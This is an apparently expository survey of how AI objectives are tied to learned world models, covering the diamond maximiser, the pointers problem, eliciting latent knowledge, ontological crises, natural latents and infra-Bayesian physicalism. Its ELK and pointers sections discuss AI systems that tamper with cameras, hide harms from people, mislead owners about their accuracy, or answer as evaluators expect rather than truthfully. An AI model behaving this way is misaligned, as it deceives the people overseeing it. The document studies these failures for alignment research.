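2. She knows something about it, but it is too complex to write down. Hibbard puts the physical world here. She can write a specification, which the agent later matches to some structure in the model it has learned. To specify a person, she might combine a name and address with photographs and recordings.
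3. She knows nothing about it. Hibbard says that in this case nobody can define a model-based utility function.

He doubts that other objectives do better in the last case. A designer who relies on a reward signal assumes that it correctly indicates what the agent should do, which already requires knowing a lot about the environment, and one who scores observations needs to know which observations are good.

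In the physical world, where the coffee robot must act, its objective depends entirely on matching the specification to part of the learned model. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but does not explain how they work. In the toy world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which picks out $r$ because the model has exactly one such variable. If the model had two or none, the specification would fail, and the agent would either stop working properly or keep learning to try to find a match.

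Even a unique match may not have the intended meaning. Suppose the agent's model stored the opposite of $r$, with a 1 wherever $r$ is 0. With two extra negations in its rules, this inverted model would predict every observation as well as the original, so no amount of data would favour either. But an agent using it would set its switch to the wrong value every time. Hibbard's agent avoids the inverted model only because that model's rules are longer. The preference for short programs thus serves the same purpose as natural properties do for Lewis, but program length depends partly on the programming language.

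### Looking for diamonds inside a program

The toy model is small, and its designer chose the language. The diamond maximiser thought experiment shows what happens without these advantages. The task is to write a program that would use unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond has a precise physical definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. mlogan complained that nobody could write a trustworthy definition of having coffee in terms of atoms, but the designer can define diamond that way.

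A designer might start from AIXI and replace its reward with the amount of diamond. She would then have to find diamond inside the arbitrary programs that AIXI uses to predict its sensor data, a problem that an objective about reward avoids. Even if one program contained an accurate simulation of every atom in the world, she wouldn't know what format it used or where in it to look for carbon, and no one has a general rule for working this out.

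Some programs might predict the camera's bits very indirectly. One could simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and starts predicting the bits. To count diamonds in the real world, the designer's function would have to locate this civilisation and decode its members' thoughts, which would work only if they had already worked out the number. A gigantic lookup table could also predict the bits without representing diamonds anywhere. So some predictors probably contain no representation of diamonds for a general rule to find.

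One remedy is to allow only hypotheses in a format that the designer understands. In the strictest version, every hypothesis is a simulation of atoms in which carbon atoms are labeled 6. The designer's function then counts the atoms labeled 6 that are bonded to four others with the same label. This works only while the format's physics is adequate. If the physics changed, the function would have nothing suitable to count.

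A looser version allows any dynamic Bayesian network, a model that lists variables and gives the probability of each variable's value based on the variables that influence it. Hibbard's toy model is one. Because the network is a causal model, the designer can search it for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If she understands the language well enough, she can also search for a structural description, such as small things each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron.

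Such networks can represent any program with limited memory, so the best network might be a simulation of some other program, as opaque as any program in AIXI. The search for causes also has the same problem as the causal theory of reference, because the diamond, the light and the camera's sensor all help cause the picture. If several structures fit, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but it would have to find its programmers in the model too. A practical agent would also use models at several levels of detail. It might represent a ring as a single object when shipping it and the ring's stone as a lattice of atoms when analysing it, and the objective would have to be consistent across both levels.

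A narrower language makes it easier to find diamonds in a model, but also makes it more likely that no model in that language fits the world well. Nobody has shown that an intermediate language can be narrow enough for diamonds to be found in its models and still broad enough to fit the world.

### The pointers problem

The designer of the diamond maximiser can at least say exactly what she wants, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that even the inputs to most human values are hard to identify. He claims that people's values are a function of latent variables in their own models of the world. We infer trees, cars and friends from the light and sound we receive, and we care about the things we infer. Someone can value the happiness of people he'll never meet or even think about.

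People also want these variables to actually have good values, not just to believe that they do. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible futures and asks him to rank them. In one future, a government is killing people in a remote region, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that future highly. He gives low ranks only to futures where mass graves appear in the news. The system might infer that he wants the killings kept out of the news. It would then have learned to improve his estimate of how good the world is, even if the world gets worse.

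The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask him to rank those, but then he'd have to predict their consequences, which he may lack the time or knowledge to do. Some actions may not even fit into his model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's model.

Let $X$ be the variables in a person's model of the world and $u(X)$ his utility. He chooses actions to maximise his expectation of $u(X)$. A system that helps him should aim at $u(X)$ itself rather than his expectation of it, but $X$ belongs to his model. If the system adopts that model, it also adopts his mistakes about how the world works. If it uses a better model, $X$ may not appear there, and then $u$ has no inputs. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. The problem is to say what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a person's latent variables, and what it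 would mean to correspond.

He thinks that some variables do have counterparts. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably find the pattern useful. Ghosts have no counterpart. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are, it is unclear how a system should help.

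Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them. In a follow-up to Wentworth's post, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski thinks this is close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, in which case the system should recognise this instead of using the least bad one. He also sees no strong reason for the person to want a translation at all.

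Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A system might understand all these links without having a variable for depression, while the people who want to eliminate depression can't keep track of the links. If the system went back to the human model, it would treat the condition badly. If it tried to convince people that depression was gone, it would be deceiving them.

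Demski proposes that the person should believe, by his own model, that the system's estimate of the variable correlates with the variable's true value. A correlation with the person's own estimate isn't enough, since a system could achieve that by fooling him. He may well believe that the system's estimates are better than his own, just as he might trust a distinguished psychiatrist to judge how depressed he is.

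For instance, suppose the owner of the coffee robot believes that the robot identifies drinks correctly 95% of the time, while he is right 80% of the time from across the room. Their mistakes are independent, and before either looks, coffee and cola are equally likely. If the robot reports coffee and he thinks he sees cola, his own beliefs imply that the drink is coffee with probability

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

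He should therefore want the robot to act on its own estimate, although he has no idea how it represents coffee.

Demski applies similar reasoning to a man who tries to please the ghosts of his ancestors and explains honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in those terms. If the man learns that there are no ghosts, he may have no reason to please them, but he must still decide what to do with the values he based on them. He might keep his rules and drop the explanation, give up everything he had justified by ghosts and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing, or try to work out which values he would have held anyway. A system could perhaps predict his first reaction, but he might not trust that reaction. Demski thinks the man needs philosophical help in deciding how to revise his beliefs, and that the revision he would endorse after careful thought should determine what his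 values apply to. Wentworth agrees that a full solution needs something like this, but expects a general method to find the right counterpart in most ordinary cases.

Demski's proposal avoids imposing a mapping from outside, but its weakness is that it relies on what the person believes about the system. A robot that had misled its owner about its accuracy would pass the test, and Demski treats this kind of manipulation as a further problem. In the coffee example, the contents of the mug could show that the owner was wrong to trust the robot. For depression, Demski accepts that the hidden variable may not objectively exist. People would then have to decide what counts as a more accurate model, and the objective could still be mistaken, but only by their standards.

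### Two kinds of reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned part of this problem into a training task. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some way, so it seems to have information that the people don't.

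Christiano and colleagues want to extract this knowledge by adding a reporter to the network. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owners could then choose plans using the reporter's answers as well as the video. If the answers were honest, the objective would depend on the diamond as the predictor represents it. Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to even narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful system.

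"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers training the reporter on simple situations where people are confident of the answer, in the hope that it will stay honest in complicated ones. To show how this could fail, the paper supposes that the predictor and people each reason with a Bayesian network, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

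A reporter that they call the direct translator looks through the predictor's points, finds the diamond, and converts its position into one of the person's values. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the plan and the video and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two agree wherever people judge correctly:

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
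|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber openly takes it | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber takes it and secretly alters the camera feed | diamond | no | yes |

If the training data contains only situations like those in the top two rows, both reporters fit it perfectly. Labelling errors make the data favour the human simulator. If the labellers mistake a glass copy for the diamond in 5 of 100 situations, the human simulator matches all 100 labels and the direct translator matches only 95.

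More varied data might separate the two, and so might a regulariser, an extra training term that favours some reporters over others. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one that rewards reporters for giving more variable answers. A human simulator's answers depend only on the plan and the video, while a translator's answers change with the predictor's hidden state. But a dishonest reporter can use that hidden state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video, so its answers would vary a lot without tracking the diamond.

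Even a reporter that translates honestly will face questions that a person's concepts don't settle. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use ordinary food. A person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might ask only whether the dog is healthy. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is still a diamond. The reporter could answer that a case is unclear, and the system could avoid plans with unclear results. But the reporter would have to detect that mirroring a dog raises a question about its health and that moving it to another room doesn't, which seems to require information about what people want from a healthy dog.

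### An impossibility result and some remaining options

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to have made significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard. By 2026, researchers had done better on the second. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty relative to the agent's own model. If the agent has observed $o$ and someone asks about a variable $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest when

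$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible } \hat{y}$$

where $P_A$ is the agent's probability. An honest answer can therefore be false, although Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent are always true. This encourages the idea of rewarding true answers in training.

Their main theorem shows that this can fail. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not distinguish among agents that perform perfectly in training. The method may then produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct, a more general version of the human simulator, because, as Christiano and colleagues argued informally, both kinds of agent earn the same reward in training. If the evaluator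 does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator.

The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, so a method that it covers might still produce honest agents most of the time. It also doesn't cover methods that somehow favor the honest agent, for instance by examining the network's internal computation. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them, so the impossibility arises even if the pointers problem has already been solved. They leave for future work the question of what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's model.

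Several recent projects try to get around the ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues cite 2025 work on language models that explain the internal activity of other models, and a 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would be honest by design. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But many patterns could fit the evaluators used in training and still lead to different answers for the ideal one, so the model might answer as if for a very careful human who still can't detect a fake diamond.

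*MechELK* (2026) looks inside the network. Part of its test uses 1,200 factual questions and language models trained to answer wrongly while retaining knowledge of the right answers. Because the researchers already know the answers, they can measure whether a method recovers the truth. This task is easier than the SmartVault, where the model's knowledge concerns things people can't check and may take a form that doesn't resemble human concepts.

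The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, now describes its work as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. In *returning to arc*, a 2026 post on returning as its executive director, Christiano says that explaining in this way why a model's predictions are accurate in training could help researchers predict when they will become inaccurate. One of his examples is a model that gives truthful answers only when it infers that it is in training. He believes such explanations could also help define training objectives in terms of what causes an observed regularity, though the centre has done little on this recently. For the SmartVault, the objective might refer to whatever normally makes the diamond appear on camera. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers'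 work obsolete.

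## What happens to an objective when the world model changes

Suppose the engineer has found the variable in the coffee robot's world model that stands for the contents of the mug, and has defined the objective on it. After another year of learning, the robot has a better model, which describes the mug's contents as a mixture of several hundred compounds and has no variable for coffee. The objective still assigns utilities to states of the old model, which the robot no longer uses to describe the world.

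*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has a utility function $U$ defined on the states of one ontology, $O_0$, and comes to believe that another ontology, $O_1$, describes its environment better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Until $U$ is extended to the states of $O_1$, the agent can predict the results of its actions but cannot rank them. De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and whose designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

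AIXI avoids ontological crises because its reward is part of its percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever it comes to believe. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for what designers want.

An agent may keep working after a change in its world model disrupts its objective. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces Stuart Armstrong's classification of how dangerous such changes are. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the change scrambles the utility function so badly that the agent can't influence the function's value. He rates it highest if the change adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because the agent still pursues something and its designers may not notice the difference.

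### A corridor with one more square

De Blanc's method translates a utility function between two small models. Each model has a finite set of hidden states, a list of actions and a list of sensor readings. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each reading.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The transition matrices have a column for each starting square and a row for each square where the agent might end up. Both models are deterministic, so every column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In the old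 matrix for moving right, $T_0^R$, the second column has its 1 in the third row, because moving right from the second square leads to the third. The fourth column has its 1 in the fourth row, because the agent can go no further. The new matrix, $T_1^R$, follows the same pattern with five squares, and the matrices for moving left are mirror images of these. The sensor matrices, $A_0$ and $A_1$, have one row for each reading: "left end", "neither" and "right end". The reading "neither" covers two squares in the old model and three in the new one.

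De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state at its expected utility under that distribution, which gives the composed utility function $U \circ \phi$. He wants the map to depend on the structure of the models, not on their state labels. If the two models have the same structure, the map should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. He also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse.

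A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent could translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. So $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and the translated states should also produce the right sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, which is zero when an approximation matches the true probabilities and grows as it gives less probability to what actually happens. He adds up the divergences of the columns and chooses the maps that minimise

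$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

This version follows his description in words. The formula he printed has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which makes the dimensions of the matrices inconsistent. His best result for $\phi$ gives each new square these probabilities of matching each old one:

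| $\phi$ | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map in the other direction is:

| $\phi^{-1}$ | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
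| New square 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New square 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New square 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New square 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns of $\phi$ match each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The new second square maps to the old second, the new fourth maps to the old third, and the middle square is split almost evenly between those two. Multiplying $U$ by $\phi$ gives $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, a utility of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, though he allows that the agent might, less plausibly, stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected.

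The translation is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. In the new model, moving right from the middle square always leads to the fourth square. If the agent predicts the same move through the old model, the published matrices give the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

De Blanc's goal avoids this problem because the sensor identifies the right end. Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. The composed utility would be the third row of $\phi$, so the agent would go to the fourth square of the new corridor, and the middle square would have about half as much utility. That is correct if the designer chose the third square because it is one step from the right end, but wrong if she chose it because it is two steps from the left end, and neither model contains her reason.

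De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which makes small changes as long as they improve the result. In ten runs from random starting points, he found several local optima, which no small change could improve. He published the best of these, though a better one may exist. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large ontologies.

The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and the example depends heavily on this. The corridor is symmetrical, so if the agent didn't know how its new sensor readings and actions corresponded to the old ones, a map that swapped left and right would fit just as well, and the agent might go to the wrong end. Keeping the readings and actions the same rules out this swap, which is a small version of Putnam's shuffle.

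Pärnpuu changes the example so that the agent discovers more space than it can use. If the corridor turns out to be one row of a square grid, the agent can still reach the right-hand side. But if another row is one square longer, the agent cannot reach the rightmost square in the world, because it can move only left and right. Whether it should ignore the extra square depends on why its designer wanted it to reach the right end.

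### Diamonds in a world without fundamental carbon

The diamond maximiser described earlier counts carbon atoms and allows only hypotheses about classical atoms. Suppose its experiments reveal atomic nuclei and quantum effects.

None of the agent's allowed hypotheses describes a quantum universe directly. But a computer made of classical atoms can simulate one, so the agent's simplest remaining explanation may be that it lives in a universe of classical atoms, where an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. Its actions would be hard to predict, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds its designer wanted.

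Allowing quantum hypotheses without changing the utility function would not help. Suppose the agent gives the quantum universe a probability of 0.999. Its utility function finds no fundamental carbon atoms there, so it returns the same number, $c$, whatever the agent does. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$0.999\,c + 0.001\,E[U \mid \text{classical atoms}, a]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the choice depends entirely on the second. The agent would give up a mountain of ordinary diamond for one more gram in a universe it considers very unlikely. If the designer instead forbids quantum hypotheses, she removes the first term, which doesn't change the ranking of actions. The restricted agent therefore behaves exactly like one that believes in quantum physics but cares only about carbon atoms that are basic constituents of the universe, a preference nobody intended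 to give it.

A designer who knows about quantum fields could avoid this particular failure. But physicists have had quantum field theory for less than a century, and they may yet discover something more fundamental. A practical agent would probably run into the problem sooner, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning any new physics.

Once the agent learns about nuclei, common sense suggests that it should count a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, as a carbon atom, and shared electrons as bonds. This is an example of utility rebinding, which means changing what the terms of a utility function apply to so that the function can evaluate the states of a new model. People find rebinding easy in this case, but nobody has a general formula that reliably gives the common-sense answer.

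### When a translation decides what matters

Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons and forms the same chemical bonds. A model without neutrons can't distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, so the old utility function doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. It counts if the agent rebinds "carbon" to nuclei with six protons, but not if the new definition also requires six neutrons. Both definitions agree with everything the old function implied about ordinary diamonds.

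The history of the word "carbon" does not clearly settle whether it includes carbon-14. Chemists classify carbon-14 as carbon, and a causal theorist could say that the word always referred to the whole element. But nearly all the samples that people called carbon were carbon-12, so the history fits the narrower rule almost as well. The designer may not care about the chemists' classification either. The extra neutrons hardly matter if she wants diamonds because they are hard, but carbon-14 is a poor choice if she wants them to last forever, because it is radioactive and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

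Chimpanzees are a harder case. Suppose an objective protects persons, and the agent's first model treats a person as a single object with no parts, while a later model describes brains. Two people could agree that chimpanzees have brains organised much like ours but with smaller frontal cortexes, and that they have empathy and can work out how to reach a goal but lack recursive language. They could still disagree about how much a chimpanzee's interests matter. A definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities determines how the objective treats chimpanzees, so whoever writes it has to take a position on that disagreement.

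People argued about chimpanzees long before anyone mapped their brains, so the new model doesn't create the moral question. But the agent can no longer treat persons as objects without parts, and it has to apply the new definition to every animal it meets. This case is better evidence than carbon-14 that a translation can decide a question of value. The designer's purpose would usually settle what to do about carbon-14, whereas people who disagree about chimpanzees disagree about what the purpose should be.

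De Blanc's composed utility function can hide such decisions because it gives every new state a number. If $\phi$ matches both kinds of carbon with the old "carbon", diamonds made of either kind have equal value. If it splits carbon-14 evenly between "carbon" and "not carbon", a carbon-14 diamond is worth half as much. The half looks like ordinary uncertainty even though no experiment could show which old category carbon-14 belonged to, just as none could show which of the four old squares the middle square was.

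If carbon-12 were the only isotope, rebinding "carbon" would raise no such question. It might therefore be sensible for the agent to use a formula in clear cases and ask people about the rest. For example, a coffee robot that had learned chemistry could ask its owner whether decaf counts as coffee. The designer would still need a definition of "owner" that works in the new model, and the old definition may not work if it described the owner as an arrangement of classical atoms.

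### Terms without a single successor

Pärnpuu argues that ontological crises include several different problems, some much harder than others. The easiest cases have a bridge law, which connects a term in the old theory with one in the new, and Pärnpuu gives the molecular theory of heat as an example. But Norton (2010) points out in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that the usual bridge law, which identifies temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules, holds only in special cases and doesn't apply to heat radiation. An agent that used this law to control the temperature of a region might therefore fail if much of the region's heat was radiation.

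Multiple realisability makes the translation harder. Pain may be one kind of state in a human brain and another in a chimpanzee's, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. A utility function can still be composed, since $\phi$ can send any number of new states to the same old one, but the agent has to identify all of those new states. An agent that identified pain with a pattern it had found in human brains might do nothing for a chimpanzee in pain. Pärnpuu suggests that further evidence, such as injuries and behaviour, would sometimes help, but warns that behaviour is an unreliable guide to mental states. An agent that knows only one genetic route to blue eyes may not even realise that its list of states is incomplete.

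Pärnpuu regards incommensurability as the hardest case. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that a new scientific theory can change the meanings of old terms so thoroughly that no bridge law connects the old meanings to the new ones. Both used "mass" as an example. Kuhn noted that Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can be converted into energy. In his view, when physicists derive Newton's laws from relativity for slow-moving bodies, the results only look like Newton's laws, because the symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities.

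Norton replies that reference can survive much error if the possible referents are far enough apart. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, it contains ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Similarly, both theories assign almost the same mass to the moon, and he sees nothing else nearby that the word could refer to. He calls such a space of referents sparse. In a dense space, where there is always another candidate close by, a small change in the theory could change the referent. Norton thinks that scientific realists will tend to find the space sparse and antirealists dense, so he doesn't expect his distinction to end the dispute.

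For "mass", however, relativity supplies two good candidates. Proper mass, $m_0$, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass increases with a body's speed $v$:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true of proper mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. Neither candidate satisfies both beliefs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Newtonians' "mass" to illustrate the position of Hartry Field, the philosopher who wrote *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). On Field's account, in some cases there is no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and the term partially refers to both.

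Partial reference is a middle position between the view that the old word referred to nothing and the view that it referred to one candidate all along. It also lets us state the problem for an objective more specifically. Suppose that, before relativity, an engineer told a machine to collect as much mass as possible. The machine can either store a 10 kg body at rest or keep a body with a proper mass of 9 kg circling at 60% of the speed of light.

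| Plan | Proper mass | Relativistic mass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body at rest | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| Body at 60% of light speed | 9 kg | 11.25 kg | 10.125 kg |

The two candidates rank the plans differently. If $\phi$ gave each a weight of one half, de Blanc's method would average them and favour the moving body, but no fact about the old word supports those weights. The machine could instead prefer a plan only if it is better on both measures, but then it could not rank these plans, which violates the completeness axiom. For a robot carrying mugs at walking speed, the two masses differ by less than one part in $10^{17}$, so the engineer can ignore the question. An indeterminate term is therefore harmless while the agent stays in familiar conditions, but an optimising agent has a reason to leave them if it finds higher utility elsewhere.

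Adopting physicists' current definition of "mass" would not be enough. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that over the previous fifteen years physicists had largely come to use the word for proper mass. The arguments he describes are about which definition is more logical and less confusing to beginners. Those are good reasons for choosing a textbook term, but they have little to do with what the engineer wanted her machine to collect.

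### Natural latents

Some variables might survive a change of model because any adequate model has to contain the information in them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice and Bob could also be one agent before and after it changes its model. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

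1. Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
2. Redundancy: we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Suppose a café fills a pot with either coffee or tea and pours two cups from it, each small or large at random. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the drink and size of the first and second cups. The kind of drink in the pot is a natural latent because it accounts for everything the cups have in common and anyone can discover it by tasting either cup.

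Bob's model has no variable for the kind of drink, only a pot number from 1 to 4. Pots 1 and 2 always produce what Alice calls coffee, and pots 3 and 4 always produce what she calls tea, so the pot number determines the kind of drink. More generally, the translation theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses, if hers is natural and his satisfies mediation.

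Any alternative must also determine the drink. Let $p$ be the probability of coffee given any value $b$ of Bob's variable. Mediation makes the two cups independent given $b$, so the probability that one contains coffee and the other tea is $2p(1-p)$. This probability must be 0 because the cups come from the same pot and never differ. So $p$ is 0 or 1, which means that $b$ determines the drink.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee under these assumptions. Bob could use the whole of $X_1$ as his latent variable, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $X_1$ is known. He could equally use $X_2$. Alice's variable is therefore certain to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

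Exact natural latents are rare, so it matters that the theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. Temperature is a more useful example. Any moderately large portion of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and distant portions are nearly independent once we know it.

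An engineer who defined her objective on a natural latent would therefore have some assurance that a later model would still contain what the objective needs. The assurance has limits:

- Alice and Bob must agree in their predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a crisis often begins because the new model predicts something different. They needn't agree about everything, so Newtonian variables might carry over for slow bodies, where relativity gives nearly the same predictions, but not for fast ones.
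- Many variables are not natural latents. If each cup showed the right drink only 80% of the time, one cup would leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the pot. Grouping many cups together on each side would help, but some things that people value may have no such repeated evidence.
- The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists without giving a method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.
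- In the approximate version, the error is an average over what the agents expect to observe. An agent that optimises could make rare situations common, including those where the translation is wrong.

Natural latents also don't settle how to value carbon-14. If "carbon" was a natural latent in the old model, a suitable variable in the new one will determine which atoms the old model would have called carbon. But the new variable may distinguish between isotopes, and the theorem doesn't determine whether they should be valued differently. The theorem also doesn't solve the pointers problem for something like depression, which may have no single variable behind it.

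### Utility over computations

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposes writing the objective in terms that stay the same when the physics changes. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) define an agent's preferences over which computations the universe runs and what those computations output. A universe of atoms and a universe of quantum fields could both run a program that adds two numbers, so an objective about that program would apply in both.

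The proposal began as an answer to another problem. An agent like AIXI describes the world by predicting its own observations, so the laws of physics aren't enough for it. It also needs very complicated bridge rules that translate, for example, quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera. The agent might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels go black. A physicist would dismiss this because nothing in physics singles out that camera. But "all the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of the agent's observations, so an agent that favours short hypotheses would take it seriously.

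Kosoy's agent instead considers hypotheses that describe the universe from outside. It knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code runs. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. Each hypothesis combines a set of physical states, $\Phi$, with beliefs about $\Gamma$, the possible outputs of all programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about computations the physical universe makes real. Different hypotheses may have completely different physical states, but the agent's loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is, takes only computational facts as input. The agent therefore never has to look for carbon or coffee in an unfamiliar $\Phi$, much as AIXI never has to look for its reward inside an unfamiliar program.

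Ordinary probabilities aren't enough to define which computations the universe is running. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, it can't meaningfully ask whether the universe is running that calculation. Kosoy and Appel report that under ordinary Bayesian beliefs, nearly every program counts as running all the time. They instead use infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent can hold a set of probability distributions without assigning weights to them, and choose the action with the best worst case across the set.

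The theory also restricts what an agent may want. Under its monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make an outcome worse. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. If $L$ is the loss, then

$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red only}) \ge L(\text{both}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green only}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

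If the green room is a torture chamber, the agent still can't prefer having no experiences to being in it. More generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating another, separate world never makes things worse. A commenter objected that people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy replied that she didn't know how to reconcile the principle with human preferences, though she listed some possibilities. About a year later she called this the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

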